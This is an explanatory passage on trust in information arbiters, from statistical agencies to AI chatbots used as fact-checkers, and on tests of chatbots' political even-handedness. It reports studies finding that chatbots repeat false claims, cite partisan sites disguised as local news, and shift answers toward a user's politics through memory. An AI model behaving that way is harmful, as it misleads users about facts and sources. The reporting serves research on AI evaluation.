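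The prosecutions continued anyway. Georgiou needed three acquittals on the charge of inflating the deficit, because the Supreme Court overturned the first two. A former ELSTAT executive also sued him for slander over a 2014 press release in which he asked why he was on trial when the courts had never investigated the earlier, faulty statistics. He lost, though the executive later dropped the case, according to *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues*. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his trial for releasing the corrected figures without a board vote had been unfair (Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*). Other statisticians who inherit bad figures could conclude from his case that it is safer not to correct them.

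### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 imagined news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant, and bad news affected it much more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 Britons about genetically modified food.

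Some of this asymmetry is sound reasoning. In the earlier worked example, an accurate arbiter is right 90 per cent of the time and a worthless one 50 per cent. Each confirmed success multiplies the odds that the arbiter is accurate by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each confirmed error multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. After one error, the arbiter needs three successes to recover, because

0.2 × 1.8² = 0.65, but 0.2 × 1.8³ = 1.17.

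If people expect an accurate arbiter to be right 99 per cent of the time, it needs six.

Argentina supports Slovic's claim less than it appears to. INDEC's inflation rate lost its credibility within a year and did not regain the IMF's approval until 2016, but most of that delay was due to the manipulation itself, which lasted almost nine years. After the government changed, regaining approval took only 11 months. How quickly suspicion returned in 2026 is better evidence that the damage lasted, though Argentines could reasonably worry about a postponed index even without that history.

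The British case fits the claim badly, because people kept trusting the ONS for several years after the quality of its main labour survey fell. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which found that people's existing trust affected how they responded to good and bad news, fits this case better. The Reuters case cannot test the claim, since nobody measured how opposing parties viewed Reuters before and after the altered photographs.

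### What the recoveries had in common

Each organisation brought in new leaders and did something about its past work, and the three statistical agencies also had outside checks.

| | New leadership | Outside verification | Past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | New chief photographer for the Middle East | Bloggers found the first fake, but the inquiry was internal | Withdrew 920 photographs |
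| INDEC | New head after the 2015 election | IMF | Restated GDP and warned users about inflation figures |
| ELSTAT | Georgiou, from 2010 | Eurostat | Revised the deficit |
| ONS | New permanent secretary | Office for Statistics Regulation | Revisions expected |

Four cases are too few to prove that these steps restore trust, especially since Britain's recovery is unfinished. Argentina gives the best evidence that leadership matters, because INDEC's new index of 2014 failed under the old political leaders and its replacement succeeded under new ones. Restating old figures also shows that the new leaders will admit what went wrong, but it gives critics something new to attack, as happened to Georgiou.

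Greece took all three steps and won back its lenders' confidence, but Eurostat's approval could hardly reassure Greeks who blamed the EU for austerity. In Slovic's study, the only good news that did much to raise trust was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. A panel that included Greek critics of the bailout might have been more persuasive than an eighteenth approval from Eurostat, if its members were willing to accept what the data showed.

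## Using AI chatbots as fact-checkers: accuracy and who believes them

A chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, so anyone judging its accuracy has to collect many answers. By contrast, when Reuters sent out an altered photograph, every client received the same picture, so one blog could expose it for all of them. X is a good place to collect chatbot answers because people there question chatbots in public.

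### Asking a bot about a post

A user who doubts a post on X can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, in a reply and ask "is this true?" Grok answers in the same thread. In a sample from early 2026, Wack and Warren found that Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. When a post in the sample also got a visible community note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Users can also tag Perplexity, an AI search service.

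*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) was the first large study of fact-checking requests to AI chatbots. The newest version, from September 2026, adds two authors and is retitled *Fact-checking using AI*. It counts 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, posts mentioning Grok averaged 1.27 million a day in 2026 and reached 1.8 million on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A few days later, Elon Musk urged users to check posts with Grok.

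Most mentions of Grok are not requests for a fact-check, and some of the requests are jokes. Wack and Warren used an AI model to sort their sample, and it classed 24 per cent of the questions as rhetorical or not really questions.

Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok to check a post, while Democrats are more likely to ask Perplexity. But supporters of both parties mostly question posts by Republicans, and both bots are more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate, as were raters on Community Notes. Republicans would find it harder to blame liberal editors for Grok's ratings than for PolitiFact's, because Musk owns Grok and Republicans prefer it. The ratings still don't prove that Republicans' posts are less accurate overall, because users may pick weaker posts from one party than from the other, and both bots may rely on the same news sources.

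Letting users choose the claims also changes the mix of verdicts. Wack and Warren compared Grok's roughly even split between true and false with the verdicts of 39 professional fact-checking organisations, which rated only 8 per cent of claims true. One exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated 74 per cent of its claims true. A bot that answers whatever people ask is less open to the charge that its editors look for one side's mistakes, but its users now do so themselves.

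Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the programme's earlier trend predicted. Something else could have caused the shortfall, but if Grok did, users were replacing a system that requires agreement between opposing camps with one that a single company controls.

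### Do the bots agree with each other, and with people?

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Renault and colleagues reported that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated. In 13.6 per cent of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, at least one of them must have given a less definite answer.

Wack and Warren found a similar pattern when they had a Perplexity model rate the posts in 600 of the questions from their sample. Where Grok had rated a post true or false and Perplexity could reach a clear verdict, the two agreed in 291 of 355 cases, or 82 per cent. In the 200 cases where Grok gave a mixed verdict, Perplexity rated the post accurate 100 times and inaccurate 67 times. The researchers had told Perplexity to judge only the central claim and overlook missing context, which made mixed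 verdicts less likely. As with PolitiFact and the Washington Post, most of the disagreement was over claims that are partly true.

Two bots can agree and both be wrong, so Renault's team also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. In the newest version of the paper, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

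That makes Grok 3 about as consistent with a professional as another professional would be, but the standard is low. If the three ratings were equally common, two people guessing at random would agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, which removes agreement due to luck, would then be

(0.593 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.39

for the humans and 0.37 for Grok 3. Both are below the 0.52 that an early draft of the study of PolitiFact and the Post had called far too low. These were posts that somebody had doubted enough to query, so they were probably harder than average. With only 188 of them, either percentage could also be several points off. xAI, the company that makes Grok, has since replaced Grok 3, and the comparison does not show how its successors would do.

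### Tests with known answers

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. They asked each model to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim, and treated PolitiFact's rating as the correct answer.

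The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, let *P* be the share of the model's uses of it that match PolitiFact's, and *R* the share of PolitiFact's uses of it that the model finds. The score for that rating is

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

and macro F1 is the average over all six. A perfect model scores 1. If the ratings were equally common, a model that guessed at random would score about 0.17.

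The models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 without outside help, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Extra reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's had trouble finding anything useful.

Most users would find the models better than these scores suggest. A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact said "Pants on Fire" gets no credit, though a reader would learn from either rating that the claim is false. PolitiFact's assessor had warned that outsiders would struggle to reproduce its middle ratings.

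The researchers then gave the models the most relevant entries from a collection of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Scores rose by 233 per cent on average, and the best setup reached 0.90, up from 0.27. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. That goes a little too far, because the test claims also came from PolitiFact. The models could read PolitiFact's findings on a claim before reporting its rating, which is easier than checking the claim independently. A rumour that began an hour ago would have no such summary until someone wrote one.

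Other tests have used false claims that were circulating at the time. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on ten such claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites and data on false claims, and AI companies are among its potential customers, so it stands to gain if chatbots look unreliable. On the audit's web page, it asks readers for their contact details and invites them to enquire about working with the company.

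NewsGuard also helped with a test in which chatbots did well. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. NewsGuard had no commercial reason to want the chatbots to do well, which makes this result more credible. But the result doesn't show that chatbots improved after January, because the questions were different.

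The same chatbot can give different answers depending on how people access it. In a test published in August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found errors about wars, AI-generated images and the royal family. It used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) through the connections that software developers use. Google replied that when it tried the claims on Gemini's website, "they were consistently debunked". Both accounts could be true, since Full Fact says it cannot tell which version a member of the public is using.

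Chatbots have been particularly weak at checking images and video from wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found Grok inconsistent about footage of the June 2025 fighting. Grok still missed manipulated material during the larger war of 2026, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Only about 5 per cent of the answers in Wack and Warren's sample dealt with whether an image or video was genuine, so a bot could do well on most questions and still fail often in the first days of a war.

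### What the answers cite

Someone who distrusts a verdict can check the evidence only if the answer identifies it. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. PolitiFact would break the fact-checking industry's code if it published verdicts without identifying its evidence.

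When models do cite sources, their choices can raise the same suspicion as Wikipedia's source ratings. The models with web search in the PolitiFact test cited PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard rated nearly 99 per cent of the sources as generally credible, but the sources leaned left overall, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. The Stanford researchers leave open whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the supply of news, though the cause may not matter to a Republican who already distrusts CNN.

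In September 2026 NewsGuard audited 168 chatbot answers about the US elections and found that 48.2 per cent cited partisan sites posing as local news. Such a site may carry the name of a town while a political group pays for its articles. Two news researchers wrote in Politico's magazine that month that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). The percentage doesn't measure errors, since an answer can cite a partisan site for something as harmless as a candidate's age. But a voter who follows the link and sees what looks like a small-town newspaper is still misled about who is behind it.

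### Who changes their mind

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants learned which chatbot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's, but not to Perplexity's.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether people accept corrections only from a chatbot that shares their politics. They used 705 American participants and two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT 5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. One bot searched only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where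 possible.

Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, from 1 to 5. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again. In the first study, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other bot for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose a bot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

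| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bot's perceived politics made little difference. People lost about as much trust in a false headline whichever side they thought the bot was on. The exception was in the first study, where a bot that seemed politically distant did less to raise trust in true headlines that favoured the other side than a bot that seemed closer to the middle.

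Wrong verdicts also persuaded people, so a bot's accuracy matters a great deal. If a bot is right about a share *a* of true headlines and wrong about the rest, the first study implies an average change in trust of

0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*).

Trust in true headlines rises by 0.74 points when a bot is 90 per cent accurate and by only 0.17 points when it is 60 per cent accurate, and starts to fall when accuracy is just below 51 per cent. In practice, people might learn to ignore a bot that was wrong so often. The bots in the studies correctly labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of headlines, depending on the bot, the study and whether the headline was true. He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT labelled only 15 per cent of true headlines as true.

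The study had no control group that rated the headlines twice without using a bot in between, so some participants may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. Participants also had to talk with the bot, whereas most people on X just scroll past its replies.

The two experiments can be reconciled. The bots that He and colleagues tested had a political slant but no reputation, while Grok has a famous owner, Elon Musk. Partisans may be reacting to him more than to anything in the answer.

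Reputation probably matters most when people decide which bot to ask. When He and colleagues let people choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, 89 per cent of liberals and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Republicans and Democrats on X have split similarly between Grok and Perplexity. This sorting does less harm as long as rival bots mostly reach the same verdicts, as the two in the experiment did.

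Researchers disagree about whether conservatives respond better to AI fact-checkers than to human ones. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes two experiments, run in the United States and Britain in 2020 and 2022, in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment with 1,450 Republicans, using real statements by Donald Trump, which suggested that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce their engagement with false posts. The experiments measured different things, but the newer result is probably the better guide to current chatbots because few people had talked to one when the earlier experiments took place.

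### Low trust and growing use

Few Americans say they trust chatbots. In an AP-NORC poll in the summer of 2026, only 7 per cent of adults said they had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in information about the government from chatbots. Nine per cent said they would be very or extremely likely to consider something factual because an AI bot had verified it, compared with 17 per cent for the media and 49 per cent for scientists.

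The poll and the experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the poll asked about chatbots in general, while participants in the experiments read a particular answer with reasons and often sources. Similarly, warning labels from professional fact-checkers reduce belief in false headlines even among people who distrust fact-checkers. The participants in He and colleagues' experiments had also signed up for paid online surveys, and may be more comfortable with software than the average adult.

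A source that so few people strongly trust cannot yet have much cross-party trust, whatever the gap between the parties. But the share of adults who were not very or not at all confident that AI-generated information is reliable fell from 64 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026. The share who got information about the government from a chatbot at least daily rose from 6 to 11 per cent.

Many more people probably get AI answers without seeking them out than by asking a chatbot. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to check news about the midterm elections, 4 per cent named a chatbot and 37 per cent an internet search. Search engines now often put an AI summary at the top of the page, and in NPR's test those summaries were less reliable than the chatbots.

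## Testing an AI system's answers for even-handedness

A chatbot can get every fact right and still favour one side through the arguments it includes and how it words them. Researchers and AI companies have tried to measure this slant in several ways, and the same model can look neutral on one test and partisan on another.

### Political questionnaires

The simplest test is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. One question might be whether someone convicted of murder should face the death penalty, which American pollsters have asked for decades. The tester adds up the answers and places the model on a political scale. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, notes that models tested this way have generally come out as left-wing and libertarian.

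People seldom ask a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions, however. A model that picks "oppose" when it must choose might present both sides if asked an open question. The middle of the test's scale may not be neutral either, since its position depends on which questions the designers included.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, concluded that one left–right axis is not enough. They also had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. This is a concern for tests that use one AI model to judge another's politics.

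### The same request from opposite sides

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests whether a model helps both sides equally well. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the tester asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. A second model compares the two answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

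Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The comparison was slightly uneven because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave scores of 95 and 96 per cent for two newer Claude models.

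The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test. It did not put itself first, and when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, the two agreed 92 per cent of the time on even-handedness. But agreement is easy when nearly everything passes. If each grader passed 90 per cent of pairs, which is about the average of the six scores, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent by luck. Cohen's kappa would then be

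(0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56,

about as weak as the early estimate for PolitiFact and the Washington Post.

Some of the disagreements were about evasion. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer contained only the observation that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it, while Claude failed such pairs.

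A model that writes equally good essays for both sides of an issue may still lean when someone asks an open question, and even a perfect grader of those essays would miss this. Similarly, a good barrister can argue either side of a case on request, which reveals little about what they would tell a friend who asked who was right. This limits the test because most users do not ask for one-sided essays.

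### Answers to charged questions

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests whether a user's tone biases the answer. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", while the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization".

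A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's anger, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Two older models scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Answers to neutral questions showed little bias. Strongly charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly charged conservative ones did.

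OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred is political, the estimate is consistent with bias in up to 1 per cent of political answers.

The test leaves out answers that rely on web search, though a voter's question may well trigger a search. Anthropic found that its models searched the web for 92 to 95 per cent of questions about the 2026 midterms. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, OpenAI's scores are of little use for judging the sources voters saw. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions the test again but gives no new scores.

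The larger weakness is that OpenAI wrote the standard, the model answers and the grader's instructions, and the grader is also an OpenAI product. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that the public probably perceives more bias than they measure. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall objects to self-grading because a slanted model may not detect its own slant, and because people are unlikely to trust a company's verdict on itself anyway.

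### What readers think of the answers

Hall and two colleagues, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked the public instead. They asked 24 models 30 political questions, including whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. They showed people anonymous answers side by side and asked which way each leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. For 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

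The hostile media effect cannot easily explain this. If people saw every answer as hostile to their own side, Democrats would have complained of a Republican slant. Republicans did see a stronger leftward lean than Democrats did, but in a later round of ratings even Democrats saw a leftward lean in three of five major models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all thought answers without a slant were better quality. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and the change was largest among Republicans.

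In late summer 2025, raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, despite the views of its owner, Elon Musk. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96 per cent on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. The versions may have differed, but the results need not conflict, because Anthropic's test measures how a model argues a position on request, while the raters judged how it answers when left to choose.

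Readers could rate an answer well for having no slant even if it helps nobody, such as one that refuses to discuss the death penalty. Ratings also go out of date quickly, so the finding that OpenAI's models looked the most slanted in May 2025 may no longer hold.

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, adapted the same questions for the Washington Post in June. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. Grok also cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. The ChatGPT result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its models as nearly objective, though OpenAI had tested earlier models and used a different measure.

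### Maximum equal approval

A developer can't use any of these tests to decide which of two imperfect answers is better when one pleases conservatives and the other pleases liberals. In 2025, Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a rule for choosing between them. He took the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which an article should present the views of the main parties to a dispute in a way they would agree is fair. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the rule into a formula and tested it in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

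Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval, from 0 to 1, that two opposing groups give to answer *y* when the question is *x*. First discard any answer if another does better with one group and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain are called the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). The answer of maximum equal approval, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

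*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, for *y* in *P*(*x*).

Suppose a developer has three answers to a question about gun control.

| Answer | Approval from side 1 | Approval from side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Answer C has no gap, but both sides prefer B to it, so C is not on the frontier. A and B are both on the frontier, because side 1 prefers A and side 2 prefers B. B wins because it has the smaller gap of the two.

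The rule can give a poor result when the developer has tried only a few answers. If the choice were between (0.90, 0.70) and (0.65, 0.71), both would be on the frontier and the rule would pick the second, lowering side 1's approval by 25 points to raise side 2's by one. Choosing the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side would avoid this. With enough answers to choose from, the two methods should converge on the same one, and Stray and colleagues found that they gave similar results on their data.

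The experiment covered 20 American disputes, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The ten questions on each came from Reddit, a discussion site, and ranged from strongly in favour to strongly against. One on hate speech begins, "Don't you think dehumanizing language can be damaging". Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs.

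The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", so a score of 0.68 does not mean that 68 per cent approved.

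| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues where it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

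On average, the two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by only about one point. Each side approved of them only about six points less than an answer that favored its own position. A company worried about losing partisan customers could probably accept that drop.

The usual answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's scores from the two sides were nearly equal, but this was a poor kind of balance because other answers generally pleased both sides more, and Grok reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. Its scores were also nearly equal only on average. Liberals liked its answers on abortion and universal basic income more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

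Balance reduced approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion when they read the balanced answer instead of their own side's, and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on moving police funds to social services. The researchers attribute this to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

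The averages over all 20 issues are more reliable than the results for any one issue. Each kind of answer got about 186 readings per issue, or roughly 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size, so a gap of several points on a single issue could be chance. A single model wrote all the balanced answers, which were short, and some readers liked the shortness itself.

### Can approval reward evasion or error?

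An evasive answer should lose under this rule if readers find it useless, as answer C did. The comments support this to some extent, since participants complained about boilerplate and praised answers that engaged with difficult subjects. But the researchers did not test this directly, because they did not write any deliberately vague answers. The rule also cannot expose an evasive answer unless the developer has a better one to compare it with.

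A more serious problem is that the rule can select an inaccurate answer. Suppose one side is wrong about a factual question. A correct answer might score (0.85, 0.40), and an answer that treats the question as open might score (0.60, 0.58). Both are on the frontier, so the rule selects the second, which is false balance. The rule could also select an answer that repeats a mistake both sides share, as can happen with bridging on Community Notes.

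For this reason Stray and colleagues restricted their test to questions of value, such as whether people favour a carbon tax, and not whether the climate is changing. They expect readers would still punish misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that for future work. An experiment by He and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because people who read a chatbot's wrong verdict on a headline tended to believe it.

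Answers to questions of value can contain factual claims too. An argument about the minimum wage, for example, will usually include a claim about jobs. A developer could fact-check every candidate answer first and compare approval only among those that pass. The developer would again have to decide whose fact-check to use, but only for specific claims.

Somebody also has to decide which positions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it. A chatbot that did this would include a popular belief with no good evidence, which Wikipedia's due weight rule would exclude. On some questions, no answer may satisfy many people. Stray had a small model write three answers on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, the question that divided Wikipedia's editors, and guessed that even the best possible answer might win only 20 per cent approval from each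 side.

### When each user gets a different answer

These tests send questions to a model that knows nothing about the person asking, but ChatGPT can draw on its memory of a user's earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test of this effect in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted the same questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. One question was whom to vote for, given that the user cared most about the cost of living.

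Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each ChatGPT answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They weren't told whether memory was on. Turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. ChatGPT made an open recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

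The shift is small, less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. If it was the same size for both parties and scores followed a bell curve, a Republican's answer would lean further right than a Democrat's about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if memory made no difference. The results are preliminary and depend on AI judges.

ChatGPT's answers already varied by chance, but memory makes them vary with the user's politics too. Even a small shift of this kind matters to an information arbiter, because opponents no longer receive the same report, whereas the students who disagreed about the Beirut broadcasts had all watched the same ones.

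A chatbot that gave every user an answer from that user's own side could also appear even-handed. The scores in Stray and colleagues' experiment suggest that conservatives would rate such answers 0.74 and liberals 0.75. These scores are higher than those for the balanced answer and just as close together. The formula avoids this problem by requiring both groups to rate the same answer, but a company that only surveyed its users' satisfaction would not notice whether its answers were balanced or personalised.

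### Eight parties in Sweden

American tests usually assume two sides, but Sweden has eight parties in parliament. Before its election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They combined 107 proposals, most of them from online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each prompt had a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated each text from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against).

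One proposal was to introduce a third legal gender. Leaving out refusals, the neutral requests drew 74 texts from Grok: 11 wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Its position was therefore

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46,

while the other five models averaged +0.83. The parties did not divide neatly into left and right. The Social Democrats, the main party of the left, opposed the idea as strongly as the nationalist Sweden Democrats, and the Centre Party supported it along with the Left Party and the Greens. A test that asked only whether an answer sounded left-wing would misplace several of them.

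Across the 97 proposals with recorded party positions, all six models came closest to the Social Democrats, though Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology announced the result under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

The evidence does not fully support that headline. The voting guides scored parties as −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 throughout, which is 1 point from a party with only mild positions and 2 points from a party with only strong ones, whichever side they were on. The models' closeness to the Social Democrats may therefore partly reflect how mildly the guides recorded that party's views. The neutral requests also tended to invite agreement, and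 no model mostly opposed any proposal. A model that supported lower taxes in one text and higher taxes on the rich in another could be placed in the political middle without writing a single balanced text. The researchers had not yet finished checking the AI ratings against human ones.

GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than any other model. The Washington Post had found the opposite weeks earlier with American questions. The language, the tasks and possibly the version of the model all differed, so a good score in one country doesn't reliably predict a good score in another.

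The finding about Grok is better supported, because all six models received the same requests. Grok's texts were less favourable than the others to a third legal gender and more favourable to repealing the existing law on gender recognition, so a tendency to agree with every proposal cannot explain the pattern. They were also more supportive of deportations and of prison sentences for children. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connected this with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own politics, but the texts alone cannot show whether the pattern was intentional.

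## Keeping owners and governments from tilting an AI system

The Swedish texts could not show whether anyone at xAI meant Grok to answer differently from its rivals. Grok's instructions are better evidence of intent, because xAI has published many of them and outsiders have compared Grok's answers before and after several changes. But a developer can also change a model's politics in other ways, most of them harder to see.

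| Where | How it changes answers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model picks up facts and attitudes from the text it learns from | Very little |
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and further training favours the kind they liked | Rarely the raters' politics or instructions |
| Written principles | The developer trains the model to follow a document about how to behave | The document, if the developer publishes it, as OpenAI and Anthropic do |
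| System prompt | The model reads standing instructions before each conversation | The prompt, if the developer publishes all of it |
| Search sources | The model reads some web pages before answering | The pages it cites, but not those it never found |

Search can tilt an AI system's answer without anyone intending it. In a study of party recommendations in Japan, described by Stanford FSI, Andrew Hall and co-author Miyazaki found that a model treated the Communist Party's newspaper as ordinary news media. Letting models search X made their recommendations more left-wing, the opposite of what one would expect from American experience.

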